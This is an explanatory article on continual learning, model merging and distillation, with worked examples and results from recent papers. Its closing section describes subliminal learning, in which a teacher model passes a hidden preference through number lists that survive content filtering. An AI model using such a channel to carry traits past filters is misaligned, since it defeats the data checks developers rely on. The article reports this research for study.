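Averaging keeps what the users have in common and cancels out their differences. If one user's corrections produce a gradient of 0.3 for some weight and another's produce −0.3, the average is zero and the weight doesn't change. To suit both users, the company would need a separate set of weights for each, trained on only that person's data.

Patel argues that continual learning and sample efficiency are closely connected problems. A person can learn a lot from a day at work, including how the organisation fits together and what usually goes wrong, but the same day provides too few examples for gradient descent to make a model more capable.

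A company can make separate weights practical by leaving the shared model unchanged and training a small set of additional weights on top, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. According to Transformer, each set uses about as much memory as a short phone video. LoRA works for small adjustments but not for large new skills.

Training the main weights on one user's data also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because the gradient is computed only from errors on the new data, so it doesn't account for damage to other skills.

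Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A new task requires an output of 1 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 1 but leaves the second at 0.5, because that weight is multiplied by 0. The network now outputs 1.5 on the old task. Weights of 1 and 0 would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of old and new examples finds them.

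Developers often mix old data with new when they update a model. This reduces forgetting, but it means processing a lot of old text to add a little new knowledge, and doing so separately for every user would be very expensive. The brain appears to avoid this problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

### Learning from another agent's experience

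Training each model on recordings of what others have done may not overcome the shortage of data. Genewein and colleagues cite the point that watching another agent's experience can be insufficient for learning to act.

Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney, researchers at DeepMind and Google, demonstrated the problem in 2021 with pairs of networks learning Atari games. Both networks in a pair trained on the same recorded play, but only one chose the moves. The other usually ended up playing far worse.

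These networks learn by estimating the score that each possible move will lead to. If both overestimate a move, the one playing will try it, lose a life and lower its estimate. The one watching will keep its mistaken estimate if the recordings rarely include that move, and when its turn comes to play, it will choose the moves it overrates. Novice stone knappers at St Andrews had a related difficulty, as watching a tutor helped them little more than looking at finished flakes.

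Identical copies training together can usually learn from each other's mistakes. They have the same weights, so a mistake one copy makes is one the others would have made too, and the correction helps them all. Experience from a person, a different model or a much older version may contain mistakes the learner would not make, so correcting them may not help it. Imitating a good player's moves directly is safer than estimating scores from recordings, but an imitator may still not know what to do in a position the player never reached.

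### How soon continual learning might work

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was important. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

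Transformer, which collected these views early in 2026, also quotes people who think the question matters less than it seems. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a long enough context can replace changes to the weights. Patel mentions the common remark that new employees take six months or more to become useful. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, or some 2.7 million tokens at his figure of 2,000 words an hour. That is not far beyond the one to two million tokens that the largest contexts held in early 2026. But an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a model that also had to watch the work would need a billion, which would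 fill about 330 terabytes at Llama 3's rate. Amodei has also told Patel that models may do worse when they run on longer contexts than they were trained on.

Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, attracted more attention than any other research result. In this design, some layers of the network change quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly to protect what the model already knows. A test model built this way, called HOPE, did better than standard networks on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real use. When an investor asked the lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, whether the work was enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks such methods "probably" just make a model forget a little less.

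Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field is three to five big papers away from a solution. Patel has become more hopeful, and his newer essay describes how continual learning might work by the end of 2027. A model would spend a week on a job, and if the user approved of the result, the developer would train that week's lessons into the shared weights, perhaps by having the model imitate its more experienced self. He also notes that nobody has yet released a model that learns different things for different users, which is a poor sign for Douglas's prediction.

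Companies test models for safety before release. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that these tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning afterwards.

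## Merging separately fine-tuned models

Merging combines models that were fine-tuned separately, without synchronizing their weights during training. Copies that pool their learning as they train synchronize often, and even in DiLoCo they return to a shared set of weights every few hundred steps. In a typical case for merging, one team fine-tunes a base model on medical questions, another fine-tunes the same base model on computer code, and someone with both sets of weights later wants one model that can do both jobs.

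Merging produces that model by arithmetic on the weights, with little or no further training. Crisostomi (2026) points out in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis from Sapienza University of Rome, that people can do it on an ordinary computer, sometimes without a graphics chip, and often without the specialists' training data.

### Task vectors and averages

The basic quantity is the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the base model. It gives the distance and direction that fine-tuning moved each weight. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and τ₁ to τₙ for the task vectors of n specialists, the simplest merge is:

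θ_merged = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n

When all the specialists share a base, this is the same as averaging their weights.

Two specialists start from a two-weight network like the one in the catastrophic forgetting example, but with base weights of 0.2 and 0.2. Specialist A learns to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Fine-tuning raises its first weight to 1 and leaves the second alone, so its task vector is (0.8, 0). Specialist B learns to output 1 when the inputs are 0 and 1, so its task vector is (0, 0.8). The mean of the two task vectors is (0.4, 0.4), and adding it to the base weights gives merged weights of 0.6 and 0.6.

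The merged network outputs 0.6 on both tasks, which is better than the base model's 0.2, but it keeps only half of each specialist's gain. With eight specialists that had each changed a different weight, it would keep an eighth of each gain. Adding the task vectors without dividing by two would give weights of 1 and 1 and solve both tasks, but only because A and B changed different weights.

### Why the specialists need a common base

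Averaging two networks makes sense only if the weight at each position does the same job in both. A layer consists of many units, each of which calculates one number from the layer before. Reordering the units, and moving their incoming and outgoing weights to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks that start from different random weights will therefore almost never learn their units in the same order.

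Suppose the first unit of one network responds to cats and the second to dogs, while another network has them the other way round. Averaging the two networks gives two identical units that respond equally to cats and dogs, so the merged network can't tell the animals apart. Crisostomi's thesis includes a method that searches for the reorderings of the units that best line up several such networks before averaging them. It improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent when merging five models at once.

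Fine-tuning usually leaves the units where pretraining put them, so models with a common base don't need their units aligned before merging. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the property that merging relies on, linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low along the straight line between two fine-tuned models' weights. Averaging the weights gives the midpoint of that line. The property typically appears because the models share a large part of their training.

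Averaging the weights of two models can fail even when they share a common base. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, how much one token draws on another depends on the product of two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, point out that multiplying all the queries by ten and dividing all the keys by ten leaves the product unchanged, so the altered model behaves the same as the original. Averaging the two models, however, gives queries 5.5 times their original size and keys 0.55 times, which makes the product about three times too large and changes the model's behavior. Fine-tuning is unlikely to cause anything so extreme, but Maurya and colleagues merge the products instead of the separate weights to avoid this problem.

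### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Most merging methods change the task vectors, or the way they are combined, to reduce interference between specialists.

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the total by a number that the user tunes on test questions. Users can also subtract task vectors. For example, subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic text makes the base model less toxic.

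TIES first discards the small changes in each task vector. If the remaining changes to a weight differ in sign, it averages only those whose sign has the larger total. For example, if fine-tuning changed a weight by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 in three models, a plain average would be about +0.03, while TIES would drop the −0.4 and use +0.25.

DARE discards a random share of each task vector's entries and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90 per cent of the entries, it multiplies the others by ten. It then combines the task vectors as task arithmetic does. Discarding entries is meant to make the remaining changes overlap less.

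### Merging collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested these methods on many specialists at once. They took eight base models, with 300 million to 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of eight standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then merged the eight specialists from each base model by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. For each task, they measured how much of the specialist's accuracy the merged model lost.

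Losses averaged over the eight tasks were typically 10 to 25 per cent, though DARE lost more than 60 per cent on two of the base models. Losses also varied widely between tasks. With plain averaging, the merged Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights lost under 2 per cent on film reviews, but its accuracy fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent on a small test of working out what a pronoun refers to. When the task was to judge whether two questions meant the same, all five methods scored exactly 63.2 per cent, down from 88.0, most likely because each merged model gave the same answer every time.

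In a second experiment, the team took 64 existing specialist models, all small LoRA adjustments to the same model, and drew 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30 per cent on its worst task. Only one group stayed within 10 per cent on every task. The test is strict, since one bad task in eight is enough to fail it. In one group, plain averaging lowered performance on one task by 78 per cent and raised it on another by 17 per cent. Replacing the worst task with more compatible ones cut the largest loss under TIES from 71 per cent to 18 or 19 per cent.

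Cao and colleagues conclude that failure depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method, because their statistical test found a very strong effect of task and no detectable effect of method. But the test for method ignored which task each loss came from, so the large differences between tasks could easily have hidden differences between methods. DARE was also plainly worse than the other methods on most models. The finding about tasks is more secure, because the same few tasks failed under almost every method.

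The team also checked what predicts a bad merge. For all 28 pairs of specialists from one base model, they measured how much the task vectors disagreed in sign, size and direction. None of these measures tracked the losses from merging, which is a problem for TIES, a method designed to remove such disagreements. Losses did tend to be larger when the two specialists' hidden states, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text, were further apart for the same text.

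A short proof connects this distance to a limit on merging. Write hᵢ(X) for specialist i's hidden state on an input X, and let Δ² be the largest average squared distance between any two specialists. For every merged model, the average squared distance from at least one specialist is then:

distortion ≥ Δ²/4

If two specialists are a distance Δ apart, any single model is at least Δ/2 from one of them, so its squared distance from that specialist is at least Δ²/4. The paper's introduction gives a larger minimum, about Δ²/2 for large networks, but the proof treats that figure as one that a well-chosen average can reach.

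The theorem assumes linear mode connectivity. In the proof, this means that averaging weights also averages hidden states, which is at best an approximation because real networks are not linear. The assumption is also odd for a study of failed merges, because there would be little collapse to explain if every average kept the loss low. The floor holds without the assumption. It depends only on the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined, so it applies to any single model, even one trained on all eight tasks from the start. Such a model might do every task well using hidden states unlike any specialist's, so distortion is a warning sign but does not measure lost skill.

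### Why better specialists can merge worse

Horoi and colleagues tested whether better specialist models make a better merged model. They fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks, including recognising cars, house numbers and land use in satellite photographs, and stopped after different numbers of training steps. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tasks, in per cent.

| | After 256 steps | After 2,048 steps |
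|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own task | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Merged by TIES | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| Merged by DARE | 72.6 | 69.6 |

Training eight times longer made the specialists slightly better but the merged models two to three points worse, except with plain averaging, which kept improving but never exceeded 65.9 per cent. Newer methods that treat each layer's changes as a matrix lost less accuracy, and the best of them reached 84.6 per cent after 512 steps. A language model fine-tuned on seven tasks showed the same pattern. The drop was largest for merged LoRA specialists. When LoRA image specialists were merged with TIES, accuracy fell from 66.9 per cent at the best stopping point to 50.7 per cent at 2,048 steps.

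Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage from merging to memorisation. Easy examples share common features, and the model learns them early. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so the rest of training went mostly to learning unusual and possibly mislabelled pictures. To measure memorisation, the team trained 40 models on each set of pictures, leaving out different examples each time. Including a hard example in training raised the model's confidence in the right answer by 0.21 at step 256 and 0.45 at step 2,048. For easy examples, the effect never exceeded 0.01. More than half of the examples that merged models forgot were among the hardest 30 per cent.

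Leaving the hard examples out of training, however, made the merged models worse. Stopping each specialist's training as soon as its accuracy levelled off made them better. In the language experiment, this took about 270 steps on average, and the resulting TIES merge scored 77.0 per cent, against 72.2 per cent for specialists trained for 2,048 steps.

Crisostomi's thesis gives a more mathematical explanation, developed from *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025). Suppose each specialist takes one step of gradient descent, using all its data at once. Its task vector is then exactly the gradient with the sign reversed, multiplied by the step size η. Adding up the task vectors gives the same weights as one step of training on all the tasks together. After more steps, the two differ:

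θ_merged = θ_joint + η²C + smaller terms

C depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly each task's gradient changes as the weights move. Each specialist's updates use gradients calculated at its own weights, which the other specialists never reach.

In the two-weight network, merging specialist A with a new specialist C makes performance on C's task worse than the base model's. C has to output 0 when both inputs are 1, and the base model outputs 0.4. Fine-tuning C to completion lowers both weights from 0.2 to 0, so its task vector is (−0.2, −0.2). Adding this and A's task vector, (0.8, 0), to the base weights gives merged weights of 0.8 and 0. The merged network outputs 0.8 on C's task, which is twice the base model's error.

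If each specialist instead takes one small step from the base, with η = 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the task vectors are (0.08, 0) and (−0.04, −0.04). Their sum, (0.04, −0.04), is exactly the step that joint training would take. Repeating this from the merged weights eventually leads to weights of 1 and −1, which solve both tasks. But specialists that are merged after every step are no longer trained separately, so the procedure has become pooling.

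Crisostomi found that merges of image models trained for a single pass through their data did about as well as merges of fully trained ones. He acknowledges that the proof covers only the simplest kind of gradient descent, not the methods developers normally use. The proof also explains only why early task vectors combine faithfully, and the result is equivalent to one step of joint training, in which a model learns very little.

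Horoi and colleagues found that task vectors conflicted more as training went on, and the researchers attribute the worse merges to these conflicts. Cao and colleagues found that conflicts between task vectors hardly predicted which merges would fail. These findings are compatible because the first compares the same tasks at different stages of training and the second compares different tasks. Longer training could make every merge worse while the choice of tasks determines which ones fail.

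### Merges that work

Some merged models outperform the specialist models they were made from. In *Orthogonal Model Merging*, Yang, Shi and Liu (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model by rotating its weight matrices instead of adding to them. Their method, OrthoMerge, combines the rotations. The table gives average scores across the tasks in each merge.

| Skills merged | Base model | Specialists, each on its own task | Merged model |
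|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and coding | 19.7 | 28.8 | 34.5 |
| The same, plus science | 15.2 | 28.1 | 29.9 |
| The same, plus common sense | 29.0 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| The same, plus social situations | 32.8 | 44.7 | 46.3 |

The merged maths and coding model scored 47.3 on coding, against 38.5 for the coding specialist, so some of what the maths specialist had learned apparently helped with coding. Ordinary task arithmetic also beat the specialists on that pair, with 33.6. However, the maths specialist scored only 19.0 on maths, barely above the base model's 17.8, so the merge had little maths skill to lose.

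The same paper includes a harder case, which involves merging five publicly available models built on a smaller Llama model and specialised in following instructions, maths, coding, languages and safety. The specialists averaged 55.2 on their own tasks, the best merge 42.1 and the base model 27.2, so the merge kept about half of what fine-tuning had added. The safety score dropped from 80.5 to 50.9, so merging a carefully trained model with others for convenience could make it less safe.

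Yang and colleagues also merged three released models that handle both images and text, one each for spatial reasoning, reading documents and medicine. The best merge averaged 64.0 on the specialists' tests, against 63.8 for the specialists and 61.5 for the base model. It scored 54.9 on following instructions, compared with 61.7 for the base model.

Merging can produce a skill that none of the original models had. Crisostomi gives the example of combining a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get one that codes in Japanese. In his own experiments, a program searched for the best mixture of models, testing each candidate. The merged models beat all their source models by 10 to 20 per cent at tasks such as mathematics in Japanese.

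The clearest evidence of merging in released models comes from hobbyists and small teams. Crisostomi reports that roughly 30 per cent of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, were merges, and Horoi and colleagues say that these included many of the top performers. A leaderboard somewhat overstates how well merging works, because people can make dozens of merges with little computation and submit the one with the best score. Crisostomi adds that companies often average several versions of a model fine-tuned on the same task. This is much easier than merging models fine-tuned on different tasks.

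### Merging compared with joint training

The usual alternative to merging is to fine-tune one model on all the specialists' combined data. In *DivMerge*, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) describe this as the strongest baseline that merging methods have to match. They prove that one version of their method approximates it, though the approximation is only as good as the specialists. They also note that interference between merged specialists gets worse as the number of tasks grows.

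Weight disentanglement is an exact condition for merging without loss. It assumes that the tasks' inputs don't overlap. The merged model must behave like each specialist on inputs from that specialist's task, and like the base model on all other inputs. In the first two-weight example, adding the full task vectors of A and B meets the first requirement, because neither task uses the weight that the other changed. It fails the second, because an input of 1 and 1 belongs to neither task, and the merged network outputs 2 for it where the base model outputs 0.4. A and C share a weight, so no single multiplier applied to both task vectors solves both tasks. Separate multipliers, 2.5 for A's and 6 for C's, do reach the weights that joint training finds, but a merging program would need examples from both tasks to choose them.

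Joint training has the advantage that each update can take account of the other tasks. If a step that improves coding harms translation, the translation examples in the next batch help correct it. Merging uses only the specialists' final weights. It also has to fit all their skills into a model of the original size, and Maurya and colleagues argue that the merged model may need more capacity than any single specialist, because different skills can use different parts of the network. Their method can enlarge the part of the model that determines how tokens draw on one another, though this requires more computation.

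Some combinations of tasks also interfere with each other in joint training, making the model worse at them. Joint training requires all the data in one place and a new training run whenever somebody adds a skill. Merging takes minutes. The slower version of OrthoMerge needed under 20 minutes per specialist on one chip, and a faster version needed about 75 seconds. A developer who has the specialists but not their data could also train a new model on the specialists' outputs, which is a form of distillation.

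### Can copies specialise and then recombine?

Hinton's argument about sharing applies to copies of a model that average their gradients while their weights are still the same. It does not support training each copy for a different trade and then combining the results, because specialising makes the weights different.

Copies of a model that were fine-tuned separately for a short time, or on closely related tasks, can be merged with little loss and occasionally with a gain. Merging eight copies trained for longer on unrelated tasks typically loses 10 to 25 per cent of the specialists' accuracy, and may wipe out one skill almost completely while leaving the others intact. Comparing the task vectors does not reliably show which skill will be lost, so the developer has to test every skill after merging. The skills most at risk include handling the rare, awkward cases that a specialist learns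 last, which in many trades are much of the reason for hiring one.

A failed merge destroys nothing, however, because the developer still has the specialists' files. The developer can keep all eight and send each request to the right one, or store the task vectors and apply whichever suits the input, as one of Crisostomi's methods does. This keeps the skills intact but in separate models, so a question that needs two of them may go to a model that has only one.

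## Distilling one model into another

Distillation trains a new model, called the student, on the outputs of an existing model, called the teacher. A developer can also train one student on the outputs of several specialist models to combine their skills without merging their weights. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can be smaller, have a different design or start from different random weights. Distillation is the machine method closest to human teaching, because a pupil also has to build the skill in their own brain from what the teacher shows them. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

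### Learning from near misses

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They suspected that others had been slow to explore the idea because people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could be transferred to a network of a different shape. Hinton and colleagues instead equate the knowledge with the network's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for each input, which another network can learn to reproduce.

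A network that sorts photographs is ordinarily trained on pictures with labels, such as "BMW". A trained network shown a picture of a BMW gives nearly all the probability to BMW, a tiny amount to garbage truck and a far tinier amount to carrot. These small probabilities show how the network generalises, which is information the label doesn't contain.

A network first calculates a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

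p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit for answer i, and the sum runs over every possible answer j. T is the temperature, the same setting that controls how randomly a chatbot picks its words. It is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities.

Suppose a teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature of 2 halves every logit, which is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The square roots are 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32, so the softened probabilities are about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

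The student learns to match these softened probabilities and, where the developer knows the correct answer, to give that too. The loss is:

L = λT² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − λ) × (−log q′_c)

In the first term, p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer i, both at temperature T. This term is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In the second term, q′_c is the student's probability for the correct answer c at a temperature of 1, so this term is the ordinary training loss. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the second. The gradients from softened probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance the same when the developer changes the temperature.

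A student that has learned nothing might give each of the three answers a probability of one third. Training on the correct answer alone raises the first answer's logit and lowers the other two by equal amounts. Training on the softened probabilities instead moves each logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, or 0.19, −0.05 and −0.14. The third answer's logit therefore falls more than twice as fast as the second's, so the student starts to learn which wrong answer is closer to right.

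Softening matters most when the teacher gives one answer nearly all the probability. A network that reads handwritten digits might give a particular 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Probabilities that small barely affect the loss. At a temperature of 20, they rise to about 0.50 and 0.35 times the probability of a 2.

Hinton and colleagues tried this temperature on a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the usual way, but only 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. The team had shifted the large network's training images by up to two pixels to teach it that small changes in position don't matter. The small network learned much of this without ever seeing a shifted image.

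The team also removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because its bias for "3", a single number that makes that answer more or less likely, was too low. Raising it cut the misread threes to 14. The team chose the new value using the test images, so the result is somewhat optimistic. Still, the student had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

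Another test used a speech recognition network and about 2,000 hours of recordings. Trained on all the recordings, the network classified 58.9 per cent of short slices of sound correctly. Trained on 3 per cent of them, it managed 44.5 per cent with ordinary labels and 57.0 per cent with a teacher's probabilities. Distillation let the student learn from far less data, but it didn't reduce the total data needed, because the teacher had already learned from the full set.

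Distillation can also combine models that can't be merged. The team trained ten speech networks from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy to 61.1 per cent. One network distilled from that average reached 60.8 per cent. Averaging the ten networks' weights wouldn't have worked because their units didn't match, but their predictions could be averaged because all ten networks predicted the same set of outputs.

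### Text, probabilities and corrections

The simplest way to distill a language model is to collect a teacher's answers and fine-tune a student on them. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) calls this sequence distillation. Anyone who can send questions to a model can do it, whatever the design of either model. But text shows only the token the teacher picked at each step. If the teacher gave three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a reader can't tell that the other two were possible.

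Training on the full probabilities supplies this missing information for every token in the teacher's vocabulary at every position in the text. The developer needs either the teacher's weights or a provider that reports the full probabilities, and the two models usually need the same list of tokens. Softening the probabilities seems to help less with language models than with digits. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best language models at a temperature of 1, perhaps because the next word of a text is already uncertain.

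In both methods the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. When the student works alone, it will eventually make a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and its training has not covered what to do next. The networks that learned Atari games from another player's recordings had the same problem.

On-policy distillation has the student practise on its own attempts. The student writes an answer, and a program feeds it to the teacher, which calculates the probabilities it would have given at each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

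D = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i)

Here q_i is the student's probability for token i and p_i is the teacher's. D is zero when the two distributions match. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the teacher would give 0.01, that token alone adds about 2 to the loss. This method is like a knapping tutor who watches the pupil strike and corrects the angle, while the other two are like a tutor who only demonstrates.

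*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports a test of distillation on school mathematics problems. The teacher solved 20.5 per cent of them, and students of the same size and design solved 14.4 per cent before distillation. Afterwards the students outperformed their teacher, and those that learned from their own attempts did best.

The teacher's corrections become less useful after the student makes a serious mistake, as Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Everything the student writes afterwards builds on the error, so the teacher is correcting an answer it would never have written. One proposed fix is to have the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

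### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

In on-policy distillation, the same model can be both teacher and student. A model that has just read a worked solution can usually judge an attempt better than the same model without it. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the model with this extra information in its context, and the student is the model without it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this helps developers who have no stronger teacher or can't afford one.

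Distillation is also a possible route to continual learning. With self-distillation, the model that has a week's work in its context would teach the model that doesn't. Patel sees three advantages over other training methods. The developer doesn't need a checker to score the results, and the student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. The student also doesn't have to memorise the transcript, just as people don't get better at a job by memorising a record of their work.

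Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a version of this method on facts a model could not have known. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which happened after their 7-billion-weight model finished pretraining. They then generated questions and answers from the articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

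| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91 | 100 |

After self-distillation, the model could do nearly everything using only its weights that it could do with an article in its context. The process was still far less sample-efficient than human learning, because the questions and answers contained about five times as much text as the articles.

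The team then trained one model on three skills in turn: undergraduate chemistry, calling software tools and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model kept all three skills, although the team acknowledges some loss of earlier abilities. One reason may be that self-distillation requires a smaller change to the model. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a fine-tuned model ended up almost twice as far from the original as the teacher was.

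How well the method works depends on how well the model already learns in context. A 3-billion-weight model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-weight model did four points better and a 14-billion-weight model seven points better. Training took about 2.5 times as much computing and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Students also produced odd phrases, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. The demonstrations were expert answers matched to each question, much cleaner material than a week of conversations with a user. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from such conversations to future work.

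Later results are less encouraging. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a related form of self-distillation, in which the teacher is given feedback such as error messages. It calls self-distillation a "powerful yet fragile" signal that works well for specialising a model but is unreliable for adding skills one after another. The findings probably differ partly because Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to preserve old skills less well than reinforcement learning does.

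Another objection is that these methods keep adding new material without adding weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes that a model should hold new information in a fast, fragile memory, periodically move it into slower weights, and gradually add capacity. This split between fast and slow memory resembles the one between the hippocampus and the neocortex.

### What limits the transfer

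A student can be too small for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues measured this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the student's loss to a formula that has this general shape:

L_S = L_T + M × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher on real text, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants, except for M, which grows as the teacher gets better. If the student and its training data were unlimited, the bracket would shrink to zero and the student would match the teacher. For a real student, a better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because the teacher's predictions become harder to imitate. Past a certain point, the second term rises more than the first falls, so improving the teacher makes the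 student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

The formula predicted losses to within about 1 per cent. It can also be used to decide when to distil. If a good teacher already exists and computing is limited, a distilled student performs better than one of the same size trained directly on text. With enough data or computing, direct training always does as well. A developer who would have to train a teacher just to produce one student does better to train the student directly. Distillation, like copying, is therefore worthwhile when the original model is reused. Like the other scaling laws, though, the formula predicts loss on web text, not skill.

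Transfer also depends on which examples the teacher labels for the student. When Hinton and colleagues trained a student only on pictures of 7s and 8s, it misread 47.3 per cent of all test digits, or 13.2 per cent after they adjusted its biases. The adjusted rate is remarkably low for a network that had seen only two of the ten digits, but it is still many times the 0.74 per cent of the student trained on all ten.

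A student model may also learn to sound like its teacher without gaining its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT became better at following instructions and sounded like it, but fell well short on facts, coding and problem solving. Human judges had trouble noticing the difference. A modest number of examples can teach style because it appears in every sentence, but an answer to a hard problem doesn't contain the skill that produced it. Similarly, people who tried to build lasers from articles found that the articles didn't contain all the skill they needed.

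The 2023 paper concluded that companies could protect their lead by pretraining powerful base models, but it also noted that imitation is easy when the two base models are equally good. Several developers of open models now have strong base models, so the result applies less to the models of 2026 than to those of 2023.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can learn things from its teacher's text that are not expressed in it, so filtering the text does not always control what the student learns. They called this effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

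The experimenters tell the teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. The student, which is the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The experimenters then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

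In one set of runs the animal was a wolf. No reader could have found a reference to wolves in the lists of numbers. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers, and after training on the lists it mentioned them in as much as 50.4 per cent.

The effect was delicate. It was strongest when the experimenters opened the test with the same standard instruction as in training ("You are Qwen...", for a model of that name). Without that line, the 50.4 per cent figure fell to 12.9. The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA weights, which limits how complicated a change they can make. The wolf figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, peaked at rank 32 and fell to 22.0 at rank 256. When the team trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is unstable. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect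 reliably in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose details OpenAI doesn't publish.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can pass on a preference through the numbers it writes. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's hidden states by roughly the same amount in the same direction, whatever the model is working on. That shift makes it favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights, trained on those numbers, can reproduce them by learning the same shift, and so it also comes to favour cats. When the researchers reset the student's hidden states along that direction, more than half of the acquired preference went away.

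A model with different weights represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't produce the same shift in it. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo. In each model, adding the shift for a trait made its own numbers easier to predict, but OLMo's shifts made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Two models may need to share more than their initial random weights for a trait to transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer was only weak between versions of a model saved early in pretraining, and that the abilities to send and receive a trait both developed later.

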